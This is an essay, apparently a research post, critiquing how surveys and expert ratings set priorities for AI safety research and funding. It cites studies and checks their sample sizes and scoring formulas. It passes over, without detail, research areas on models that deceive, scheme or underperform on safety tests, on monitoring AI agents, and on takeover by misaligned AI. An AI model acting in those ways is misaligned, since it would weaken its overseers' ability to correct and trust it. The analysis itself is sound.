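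In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used All Our Ideas to ask 1,000 Americans about AI. The sample matched the national population on age, gender, income and region. Participants chose between statements of what they most wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". According to the nonprofit's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), its staff wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants added the other 44.

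Participants wrote all five of the top-ranked statements. The top statement, with 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. Getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild" came last with 20. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that Americans want regulation and care more about good governance than about any specific risk.

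The evidence for wanting some regulation looks strong, given the gap between scores of 66 and 20. But a statement that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it like nuclear weapons scored only 35, the third-lowest result, so people didn't support every kind of regulation. The claim about governance is weaker. Staff sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared average scores, but the top two categories, oversight and understanding, contained only five statements each. General statements may also have an advantage in this kind of vote. "That it is used to help (not hurt) people" scored 64, and hardly anyone would probably object to it, but it is too general to guide a lab or a funder. Another of the top five statements combined fact-checking, detection of hate speech, detection of planned and live-streamed violence, and refusal of harmful questions, so it is unclear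 which of these won it votes.

The moderators also limited the ranking by removing statements they couldn't act on, such as one saying that humankind shouldn't be "dabbling in AI" at all. This was reasonable for a project meant to help AI companies design tests, but it means the vote can't measure how many Americans would have put stopping AI development first.

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked overreliance, the public's top concern, only 20th by average severity. The two groups answered different questions, so they don't necessarily disagree. Someone can think overreliance is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still want companies to deal with it soon, especially if they already notice it in themselves. One participant, who used ChatGPT daily, worried that people would lose the ability to form their own opinions and could see herself "falling into that same trap".

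OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. It met six participants and agreed that overreliance needs more thorough testing, but the rest of its published response mostly described existing programmes. Two other projects listed in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* addressed different questions, so they can't show whether the 2023 ranking of risks would be repeated. In one, about a thousand Americans helped write principles for an Anthropic model. In the other, the Creative Commons Foundation asked how it should respond to AI companies training on openly licensed work.

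### Finding what the organisers missed

The best argument for votes of this kind is that they are a good way to build a list. Salganik and Levy cite an experiment in which researchers asked people what they valued in a job. Almost everyone picked one of five listed answers when the question included them, but nearly 60% gave an answer outside those five when the question was open-ended. A closed survey can therefore miss what most of its respondents would have said, with no sign of the omission in the results.

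Participants wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas in the New York survey, but they also wrote 244 of the 269 ideas overall (91%). Their ideas were worse on average than the city's own, but there were many more of them and they varied more in quality, so some were very good. One was to let ships in port plug into the electricity grid instead of running their engines. City staff said they might not have prioritised it themselves because it fell between their work on energy and their work on freight. In the AI vote, participants wrote only 32% of the statements but all of the top five, which is stronger evidence that the organisers had missed something.

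Researchers have also used wiki surveys to set their own priorities. In *Multicenter research priorities in pediatric CMR*, specialists in magnetic resonance imaging of children's hearts used one to find out which studies their hospitals should run together. They ruled out a Delphi study because they considered it closed and bureaucratic.

The 2021 poll did well by this standard. With a short post, Kokotajlo and Nabeshima collected some variables that are easy to overlook, such as whether the public will come to see AI systems as deserving sympathy, and whether things will go seriously wrong before they go irreversibly wrong. The comments were also useful, because people discussing hardware soon moved from arguing about whether the variable mattered to stating how large a speed-up they expected, which an expert could check.

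A list ranked by forum votes needs editing before anyone uses it in a more careful survey. On LessWrong, the 3rd, 11th and 19th entries were all versions of the same question, whether powerful AI will come from more data and computing power or from new ideas.

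## Surveys that rate research areas

A rating survey asks people chosen for their knowledge to score research areas from a fixed list, whereas anyone can take part in a forum vote. The results are averages to two decimal places. They look far more precise than a forum's net votes, but their actual precision depends on how many people rated each area, which was often three or four in the 2025 survey of AI safety and security research by O'Brien and colleagues.

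### Fifty-three experts and 105 research areas

The team wrote to 470 researchers in December 2024, and to another 45 in February 2025 because some subjects had received few responses. Respondents chose among 20 categories. Most categories contained three to seven research areas and took about ten minutes to complete.

For each area, respondents rated their agreement with statements about importance (preventing severe harm) and tractability (progress for $10 million over two years) from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They could also answer "don't know" or skip the area. An area's promise score is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating, with a maximum of 25.

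The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, about ten per person but only about five per area. Of the 43 who described themselves, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy. About half were academics, and only one worked for a government.

| Place | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
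| 2 | Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing how well models can deceive, scheme, persuade and understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

O'Brien and colleagues argue that forecasting new abilities would let developers and governments prepare for dangerous ones before they appear. One respondent worried that the same research would help companies build more capable models, which could cancel out the benefit. Respondents wanted more funding for monitoring AI agents but thought it should favour schemes outside direct government control, because the tools overlap with surveillance tools. The promise score has no term for harm that the research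 itself might do, so it is hard to tell whether such worries lowered anyone's ratings.

### How firm the order is

The first-ranked area has a perfect importance score from three people. A fourth person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had given it a 3 for importance, its average importance would be 4.5 and its promise would fall from 21.25 to 19.13, which would put it joint fourth with cyberattack tests. If one of the three had skipped the question, the team would have left the area out of the ranking, because it required at least three ratings.

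The search for latent abilities, which includes detecting models that deliberately underperform on safety tests, received the most ratings. Sixteen people rated it, and it ranked sixth, with a score of 18.59. With so many raters, one more importance rating of 3 would lower its score by only about a third of a point, compared with more than two points for the first-ranked area. It would still drop to eighth, because the next two areas have scores just below its own.

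Six of the top ten areas have four or fewer ratings on at least one measure. If the team had required five ratings on both measures instead of three, 34 of the 76 ranked areas would drop out. Monitoring of AI agents would come first and latent abilities second, and five of the new top ten would concern systems in which several AI agents interact. The tests for weapons, deception and cyberattack abilities would all be gone, only because too few people rated them. So the survey's best-known result, that six of the top ten areas are tests for dangerous capabilities, depends heavily on a few people. The three kinds of test in the table above also belong to the same category, so the same three or four people probably put them all near the top.

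A smaller problem is that two of the 15 areas published as most promising do not meet the stated requirement of an average of at least 4 on both measures. Safety in multi-agent interactions has a tractability of 3.86, and research into how language models reason has 3.5. Applying the rule strictly still gives 15 areas. Communication protocols and transparency between agents (16th) and pluralistic value alignment (19th), the attempt to make AI accommodate several value systems at once, would replace those two. The slip matters most for research into how models reason, because the team also lists it among the areas where progress is hard. A funder could therefore use the same document to justify either a small grant now or a long, expensive programme.

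O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many. They received 53 responses, fewer than they had hoped for. The answers were unevenly spread, and respondents' networks and the large share of machine-learning academics may have skewed them. Their caution seems right, and it would rule out choosing the second area over the fifth on scores alone. A funder could still treat the top 20 or so areas as good candidates and use other evidence to choose among them.

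The paper calls it a strong signal that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. But respondents rated about ten areas each, in fields they had chosen. If each area had a one-in-four chance of getting such ratings, and the chances were independent, about 94% of people rating ten areas would give them to at least one.

They also say that tests for dangerous capabilities are underfunded relative to their importance, but the rating questions didn't ask how much money an area already gets. The direct evidence from respondents is that five of the 31 who prioritised preparing for sudden advances in dangerous capabilities wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent.

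The team advises funders with less than $10 million to support independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for scalable oversight, and test environments for multi-agent systems. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that are too complex for people to check directly. The highest-ranked area in the survey's scalable oversight category was debate, in which models criticise one another's reasoning in front of a human judge, but it ranked only 32nd overall. The team may have meant the monitoring of agents, which ranked fourth. The short web summary by O'Brien and colleagues repeats the advice and cites "strong expert consensus", but does not give the number of people who rated each area.

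### Testing over theory

Nine of the 15 most promising areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. The three lowest-rated areas are topics in the mathematics of deep learning, including how training algorithms search for good solutions. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts prefer practical evaluation to theory.

Only three people rated each of the bottom three topics. Their answers are still interesting because they had picked deep-learning theory as a subject they knew, and bias towards their own field would have raised its scores. The two-year deadline does not explain the low rankings either, since it applies only to tractability. The topic in 74th place, on why very large networks can generalise well, scored 3.33 for tractability and 2 for importance. Its raters thought the research could make progress but would do little to prevent disasters.

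Larger groups give better evidence. Between 10 and 12 people rated the theoretical work on provably safe AI, and most of it landed in the bottom half of the ranking. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a safety requirement, came 54th. Between 14 and 16 people rated the general science of AI evaluation, and four of its areas came 6th, 14th, 24th and 25th. The theoretical foundations of evaluation came 24th, with a score of 4.07 for importance. Respondents may therefore have objected less to theory itself than to theory with no short route to preventing harm. Evaluation researchers may also be keener on their own subject than theorists are on theirs.

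The averages hide some sharp disagreements. Data-centre security came 34th, and its seven importance ratings had a mean of 4.14 and a variance of 2.14. Only two sets of whole-number ratings fit those figures: four 5s, two 4s and a 1, or five 5s and two 2s. Most of the raters thought the area important or very important, but one or two clearly disagreed. A funder would want to know their reasons, which can't be learned from the anonymous ratings.

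The team also observes that the areas with the most agreement tend to rank high. Some of this apparent consensus comes from the scale's upper limit. Ratings that average 4.5 on a five-point scale can't have a variance much above 1.75, because at least half of them must be 5s, while ratings that average 3 can have a variance of 4 or more.

The 29 areas dropped for too few ratings include the fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy research mentioned earlier. They also include all four areas on systems other than language models (robot safety among them), four of the seven areas on how language models learn and reason, and tests of how well AI can carry out AI research. Answers were spread unevenly across the categories, although the invitations had been spread fairly evenly.

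### Important, but hard to do for $10 million

Security engineering did well on importance and badly on tractability. The clearest cases are below.

| Research area | What it would do | Importance | Tractability | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | Limit who and what can reach a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply-chain integrity | Check that hardware and software come from trusted sources | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
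| Weight security and key management | Encrypt the weights and protect the keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing | Protect code and data while the model runs | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |

Ranked on importance alone, access control would be joint third. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments or large funders should pay for coordinated two-to-five-year programmes in such areas, each costing more than $10 million. This is a sensible guess, but respondents judged only what $10 million would do. More money may solve some of these problems, while others may need a new idea or cooperation between companies.

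Irregular and the research organisation RAND led the security agenda by Gekker and colleagues, which covers the same problems but draws on different experts. The organisers first interviewed five of the 30 specialists they had invited and drew up about 60 possible projects. Workshop participants added more, and the organisers merged duplicates to reach a final list of 68. Seven of the 14 participants came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Participants could leave projects unrated.

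By score, the top ten projects for importance and the top ten for cost-effectiveness have only one in common, auditing protocols for AI companies and systems. The appendix names a second, a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, but its importance score puts it 11th. Auditing is also among the subjects that O'Brien and colleagues dropped for lack of ratings. Their version concerned auditing models more than auditing companies' security, but it still shows how little a missing entry reveals about a subject's value.

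Both groups of experts thought confidential computing was important and difficult, but it ranked 23rd of 76 areas in the O'Brien survey and had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores in the security agenda. Much of this gap comes from the scoring formulas. Average tractability in the O'Brien survey ranges from 2.33 to 4.33, so the easiest area gets less than twice the boost of the hardest. The security agenda divides by a number that combines effort with existing projects, and that number is more than 400 times as large for confidential computing as for the shared resource hub, which ranked first.

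The two groups also answered different questions, one judging whether $10 million would bring measurable progress and the other how hard it would be to carry out the whole project. A huge project with easy first steps would score well on the first question and badly on the second. This may be why monitoring AI agents has a tractability of 4.22 in the O'Brien survey, while a framework for controlling what agents are permitted to do came third for importance in the security agenda and near the bottom for cost-effectiveness. The first question would be more useful to a funder with a fixed sum to spend, and the second to a government deciding whether to commit to finishing a project.

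A single rater's answer can also change the importance ranking. The national deterrence strategy came first with 46.89. With whole-number ratings and at most 14 raters, only one set of answers produces that average: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2, from nine people. If one of the 5s had been a 4, the score would have dropped by 10 points and the project would have come seventh. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small groups make their scores sensitive to individual judgements and that their conversion of the ratings may amplify extreme answers.

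Some of the organisers had a financial interest in the results. Irregular sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses that several of the recommendations could expand Irregular's market, including those for standards on red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured the authors' interests.

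Red-teaming standards scored only 18 for importance, far below the top ten, but came third for cost-effectiveness. That ranking therefore depends heavily on the effort scores and the count of existing projects. The count is a weak point for any group that makes it, because companies do a good deal of security work in private, and under the formula an area with no visible projects loses half its score when someone finds one. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone skewed the figures, but an outside group could usefully repeat the count.

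### A larger survey without a ranking

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) reached many more people, with 475 respondents. It accompanied the work of a panel of 24 experienced researchers, whom AAAI appointed to write about 17 topics, from reasoning and agents to hardware and geopolitics. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes the panel's aim as identifying the trajectory of AI research. About two-thirds of the survey's respondents were mainly affiliated with universities, a fifth were students and just over half were in North America.

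The survey doesn't rank the topics, and its percentages can't be used to rank them because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning, compared with 36% for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report. The percentages in the chapter on agents fit a group of 167 people, about a third of the total. People presumably chose themes they cared about, since 79% of those who answered on reasoning said it was relevant to their own research. If 75% of one group call one topic important and 70% of another group call a different topic important, the difference may only reflect who chose to answer.

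Comparisons within a theme are safer because the same people rated the options. On making AI systems more factual, 73% rated research on new neural-network designs important or very important, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools, a gap too small to matter much. On making systems trustworthy, 77% favoured new designs and 70% favoured models that can describe their reasoning. Only 24% favoured giving AI systems human-like personalities, a result clear enough to be useful to a funder.

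The AAAI survey's responses on evaluation support one of the O'Brien survey's broader findings. Three-quarters of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems is holding back research, and 8% disagreed. Asked for the biggest challenge, 40% chose a lack of suitable methods, 26% the difficulty of seeing inside the systems, and 18% cost and time. They were answering about progress in AI generally, with no threshold for deaths or financial losses, so better evaluation seems to appeal to researchers well beyond those who worry about catastrophes. However, AAAI didn't ask what they would give up for it.

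The panel members also interpreted the answers, and not always neutrally. Only 37% of respondents thought a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning. The chapter on reasoning, which places great value on methods that offer such guarantees, suggested that the field might need to communicate the success of those methods better. That may be right, but the respondents may also have had a considered view of what "reasoning" means.

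### Scoring each criterion separately

Health researchers have used a different way of combining ratings for two decades. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) describes this method, which Rudan developed for the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI). According to *Ideometrics*, more than 200 published exercises have used it.

The organisers first fix the context: the place, the population, the deadline for results and how much risk to accept. Dozens of experts then propose research ideas, and the organisers merge the duplicates, which typically leaves 100 to 200. The experts answer "yes" (1), "no" (0) or sometimes "maybe" (0.5) for each idea on each criterion, and leave a blank if they don't know enough. The five standard criteria are whether

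- research could answer the question,
- the answer would lead to an effective treatment or programme,
- people could deliver, afford and sustain that programme,
- it could greatly reduce the burden of disease, and
- it would make health more equal.

An idea's score on a criterion, s, is the average of the answers that aren't blank, as a percentage. The overall score is the average across criteria:

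research priority score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅)

The weights, w, are equal by default, but the organisers can change them or let funders, patients or the public set them. In one study, members of the public recruited online supplied weights for 15 criteria. Setting the weights lets these groups decide which achievements matter most, while experts judge what an idea is likely to achieve.

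In the O'Brien data, the rank of access control depends on how importance and tractability are combined. It came 44th when the team multiplied the two. It would be joint 36th with a plain average, and joint 15th if importance had three times the weight of tractability. Changing the weights therefore affects its rank much more than switching from multiplying to averaging. A funder with $1 billion and ten years to spend it might well prefer the ranking that gives importance more weight, and could calculate it from the published averages without a new survey.

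A serious drawback of averaging is that a very high score on one criterion can make up for a very low score on another. Organisers can guard against this with thresholds, for example by removing any idea that fewer than half the experts think research could answer and averaging the scores of the rest. Yes-or-no answers also show how many experts expect a benefit but give little information about its size. An idea could score 100% for reducing inequality even if every expert thinks the reduction would be slight.

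Separate criteria make it easier to see why an idea scored badly. The importance statement in the O'Brien survey covers the joint effect on risk of solving a problem and putting the solution to use. Someone who thought the research would succeed but companies would ignore it had no way to say so. A recent CHNRI exercise on severe malnutrition, *A WHO global research priority agenda for wasting and nutritional oedema*, uses separate questions for whether a study is feasible and ethical and could finish by 2030, whether it could lead to effective programmes, and whether anyone could realistically implement them. Ethiopian health specialists tried both approaches in *Setting a research agenda to advance maternal, newborn, and child health*. An online survey used a single question about whether research would produce evidence for "more effective and equitable" programmes, and an in-person meeting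 used 12 questions under four criteria.

The time horizon affects experts' ratings in health research, as it does in AI. A review of the first 50 CHNRI exercises found that most used a horizon of ten years. When horizons were short and treatments already existed, experts favoured research on getting those treatments to people. They moved towards basic discovery and developing new treatments when horizons were 20 to 30 years or no good treatment existed. The O'Brien survey's two-year horizon is very short by comparison, so its low tractability scores for formal verification and other long projects aren't surprising.

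Researchers and funders may also have different priorities. In 2009 the World Health Organization showed representatives of funding bodies 50 top-ranked research priorities on child deaths. Sixteen representatives ranked the priorities by how likely their agencies were to fund them, and divided an imaginary $100 among them. The funders' preferences often differed from the researchers' and varied between types of funder. Rudan concludes that organisers should involve funders early. None of the AI surveys above measured how attractive their top areas were to funders.

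CHNRI exercises have mostly concerned health, though an early one dealt with education in poorer countries. The published exercise closest to AI used language models to help set priorities in another field. In *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine*, 34 experts scored 157 ideas, and the organisers separately asked three language models to list the ten most important research priorities. Rudan thinks such models could now take part in every step of the process. That could speed up collecting ideas and merging duplicates. It is less clear what the models' scores would add, since they may largely repeat opinions from the published work the models were trained on.

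The exercise on traditional medicine also reports how uncertain each score is. The top idea scored 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 94%. CHNRI organisers can calculate such intervals by bootstrapping. A computer draws many random samples from the real answers, allowing repeats, and measures how much the score varies between them. This works reasonably well with 34 scorers. Like the standard error, it would fail for the first-ranked area in the O'Brien survey, because that area's three importance ratings are identical.

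Sachiyo Yoshida, working with Rudan, reanalysed completed CHNRI exercises and found that rankings stopped changing significantly after about 45 to 55 people had scored the ideas. O'Brien and colleagues had 53 respondents, but no area received more than 16 ratings. Their 546 assessments could have given 11 areas about 50 ratings each, but this would have required cutting the list drastically beforehand and asking people to judge subjects outside their own field. Yoshida also tested about 200 specialists on questions with known numerical answers. Their average answer was close to the truth in their own field but badly wrong in another specialist field.

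## Surveys about goals, safeguards and budgets

Survey organisers can ask what people should change as well as what they should study. Their questions cover which goals to pursue, which safeguards AI companies should adopt, and which problems should get more money. The answers come closer than any other ratings to measuring leverage, meaning how much a feasible effort would change the outcome. Most of these surveys measure only part of leverage, though, because respondents rate how much good a change would do but not whether anyone could make it happen.

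### Choosing what to aim for

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained why he struggled to find enough good ways to spend the money. One reason was a lack of "strategic clarity" about which intermediate goals would give a high return, or even do more good than harm. An intermediate goal is more specific than reducing AI risk but less specific than a single project or law.

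Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing such goals with experienced people in the field, and found very little consensus. They also disagreed about more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower progress in AI would be safer. Such disagreements can affect whether people expect a goal to help or do harm, as well as how much. For example, someone who thinks slower progress is safer may want to fund a campaign that someone else would pay to stop.

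One reader replied that the work seemed more neglected than difficult, and that it seemed safe to support the goal of making sure the people who will make key decisions about AI are well equipped to make them. Muehlhauser answered that there was no consensus even on goals like this, although some doubters thought them unimportant rather than harmful.

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a survey on the subject from Rethink Priorities, a think tank. For *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Räuker and Aird (2023) approached 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. They illustrated the term "intermediate goal" with examples from global health, such as developing better and cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, and suggested others. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe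 from AI and when transformative AI would arrive. Lastly, they described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage such AI with lasting good results.

Asking about funding was a good choice because it made respondents consider whether money could achieve a goal as well as how much good the goal would do. It also let those who thought a goal was harmful oppose funding it.

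Räuker and Aird's post contains none of the results. Readers who wanted a summary had to request access to an online folder and follow a policy on sharing what they found there. Aird said he approved every request, generally within a day. In July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because the folder had apparently reached its limit on individual users. The sharing policy stayed in force. These restrictions probably didn't stop funders from using the results, but they made it harder to criticize the ranking of goals publicly, which matters because experts disagree about which goals would do harm.

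### Safeguards that nearly everyone supports

Experts agree much more readily about safeguards. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), and 51 replied. Risk assessments before a model's release and tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 1.9 each. Outside audits of models, restrictions on how people can use them, and red-teaming each scored 1.8. The average across all 50 practices was 1.39, and even the lowest-rated, telling other AI companies before releasing a powerful model, scored 0.4.

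A regulator could use this result to find rules that few experts would oppose, but it is a poor way to rank the practices because respondents could give every one the highest rating. Seven practices tied for the most support, with 98% of respondents agreeing with each. The median respondent took 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per rating.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording also raised agreement, because respondents did not have to endorse a specific way to implement a practice or a date to start it. They consider this "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of practices with broad support. The disagreements are more useful to a funder. About 16% of respondents opposed the statement that companies should not release models much more capable than any existing ones, the highest opposition to any item. This is one of the few listed practices that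 would directly slow the release of better models, so Muehlhauser's contacts might have split over it too.

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to take a survey, which 76 completed and another 29 started but didn't finish. Respondents rated how well 27 measures would reduce each of four kinds of risk, from attacks on critical infrastructure to harmful discrimination, and then picked the ten they thought would work best in combination. Reporting of safety incidents had the strongest ratings, with 70% to 91% agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. Almost two-thirds of respondents included outside audits in their ten.

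Some measures ranked differently in the combinations than in the ratings. A ban on high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher, while giving vetted researchers access to models ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues offer possible reasons but warn that people may simply have answered inconsistently.

If everyone had picked ten of the 27 measures at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37% of the lists. The eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities all appeared on more than 40%, so the least popular of them may have been only slightly more popular than average.

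The ratings also cover only half of leverage, because they estimate how much a measure would help once in place but not how hard it would be to put in place. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, which is a sensible way to estimate the benefit alone. Support for whistleblower protection (66–75%) overlapped with support for a mandatory halt when a model crosses a danger threshold (51–78%), but a campaign for the halt would probably meet far more resistance from AI companies. Respondents could mark a measure as not feasible only on scientific or technical grounds, and no more than 9% did so for any measure. The ratings also exclude costs, and Uuk and colleagues stress that someone who thinks a measure would work may still oppose adopting it.

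Risk assessments and outside audits did well in both surveys. That is mildly reassuring, but the surveys are not fully independent, because Uuk and colleagues drew many of their measures from the earlier one and Noemi Dreksler worked on both.

### The survey before the 2026 summit

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees before the event. They asked where money or people should go, which neither of the previous two surveys required respondents to say. They published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them.

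The median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, raised by nine people who put the chance at 70% or more, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some of this spread comes from the question's wording. One respondent thought extinction less than 10% likely but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future where people had deliberately handed power to a successor species that shared many of their values.

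The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers used it. Those jobs include a lot of manual work. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only jobs done on a computer.

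The organisers then asked whether the community working on these risks should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to each of several problems. Answers ran from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more").

| Problem | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| "Better futures", or making the long-term future go well beyond avoiding disaster | +0.51 |
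| Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend | −0.14 |

Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more effort on people using AI to seize power. The average answer on misaligned AI, −0.14, attracted more attention because preventing an AI takeover has long been the field's central concern. That result is weak on its own. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1, which would be ordinary on this scale, the standard error would be 0.13, so the true average could easily be zero.

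The average also combines two groups with different views. Respondents who saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. The median forecast was 2033, so the groups were probably similar in size. If people's timelines determine their view of misaligned AI, a shift of a year or two in their forecasts could move the average from slightly favouring less spending to slightly favouring more. A funder could learn more from the split than from the average, and could start by deciding which timelines to plan for.

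In another question, 58 respondents chose, from 14 types of work, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. The top group was advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by only 15%. The O'Brien survey couldn't have found a preference for nontechnical work, since every area on its list was technical.

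The exact rank of technical research is less certain than the general preference for working with institutions. If everyone had used all three choices, each type of work would have received about 12 votes on average. Technical research received about nine, so a few people voting differently could have moved it to the middle of the list. The list of problems also had at least one gap, since one respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI and would have given it "much more".

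### More, less or how much

The attendees could give these answers and still consider misaligned AI important and technical research worth funding. A question about the margin is about the next dollar or the next person hired, so the answer depends on how much the field already spends and can differ greatly from an answer about total importance. As an invented example, suppose that each doubling of spending on a problem does the same amount of good, and that a doubling is worth twice as much for misaligned AI as for seizures of power by people. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the value of a doubling divided by current spending.

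| | Misaligned AI | People seizing power |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 2 | 1 |
| Current spending | $80 million | $5 million |
| Relative value of an extra dollar | 2 ÷ 80 = 0.025 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 |
| Best division of the $85 million | $57 million | $28 million |

An extra dollar does eight times as much good when spent on work on seizures of power as on misaligned AI. A respondent who accepted these figures would answer "less" for misaligned AI and "more" for seizures of power, but would still think misaligned AI is twice as important and should get two-thirds of the money.

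Asking about the margin is right for anyone with new money to spend, and it brings the survey close to measuring leverage. But the answer goes out of date as funders act on it. Once spending reached $57 million and $28 million, the same respondent would want no further change, and a funder still following the old survey would overshoot. Two people who agree completely about importance can also give opposite answers if they have different beliefs about current spending. The organisers could have reduced this difference by stating a figure for current spending.

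The word "more" is also ambiguous without a reference point. Jan, who commented on the results, thought the lean against misaligned AI was unsurprising for this reason. He guessed that some respondents wanted the whole field to grow and so answered "more" for nearly everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. At least one respondent, apparently in the first group, thought all the problems deserved much more support than they were getting and so answered mainly according to which seemed most neglected. If many respondents read the question each way, the averages combine answers to two different questions.

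"Resources" is also ambiguous, because someone who wants more skilled people to work on a problem doesn't necessarily want a larger budget for it. According to the organisers, attendees broadly agreed in their memos for the summit that AI safety was short of talented people, not money.

An earlier survey handled some of these difficulties better. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), surveyed AI safety experts for a similar meeting in 2023. They approached 54 people and 19 replied. When they asked which groups of people AI safety should do more to reach, they asked respondents to answer "much more" for no more than four groups, so respondents had to be selective. Information security experts ranked highest.

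They also asked what share of the effective altruism community's money and talent should go to AI safety over the next one to two years, and told respondents to assume that the current share was 30%. Answers ranged from about 20% to 100%. If the question had only asked whether the share should rise or fall, most of these answers would have been "more", with no distinction between a modest increase and abandoning every other cause. Even a precise share can be hard to interpret. One person who replied to Justen and colleagues suggested 25% because current uses of extra money seemed unexciting, but wondered whether the figure should be above 30% if better uses existed.

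### Who attended, and what they had read

Jan's larger objection to the 2026 survey was that it worked like an echo chamber. Organisers invite people partly for their shared ideas, tell them to read memos in which some of the most central people promote those ideas, and then poll them. The published results present the answers as the views of "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety. Several widely read memos had urged more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and this work then received the highest average. Jan thought the results useful in some sense, but guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and threats to humanity's survival.

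The organisers accepted part of this. They agreed that attendees shared some beliefs, since the meeting was about such threats, and that the agenda and some popular memos emphasised seizures of power, which some people had read before answering. But they said they had chosen which memos to highlight only at the beginning, and soon let attendees' votes decide the order. Attendees strongly upvoted memos about the risks from AI that does what its owners want, while some of the memos the organisers had highlighted did less well. The organisers also thought many people had probably answered before engaging with the memos, though they didn't have full data.

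The votes are weaker evidence than the organisers suggest. They show that the idea was popular among attendees, but people may have voted for those memos because the memos persuaded them, and sorting by votes would then have put the same arguments in front of later readers. Still, most respondents would have favoured more work on seizures of power even without the memos, unless the memos changed the minds of at least 14 of the 43 supporters, which seems a lot. The organisers could test whether the memos had this effect by comparing answers given before they appeared with those given afterwards.

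The objection about who was surveyed is harder to dismiss. Another commenter named five groups that care about the same risks but mostly think differently, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter was more worried that the survey averaged the answers of the few people who shape the field's thinking with those of many who don't, and proposed checking whether each group's sharpest critics of the majority view had been invited. Others pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away, or who work on AI's present harms, are unlikely to attend such a meeting.

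The survey is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. It is better evidence of where this network is likely to direct its effort, since many respondents help decide that. A funder outside the network could even treat a low ranking from the attendees as a reason to support that work.

### Whether a survey can find good goals

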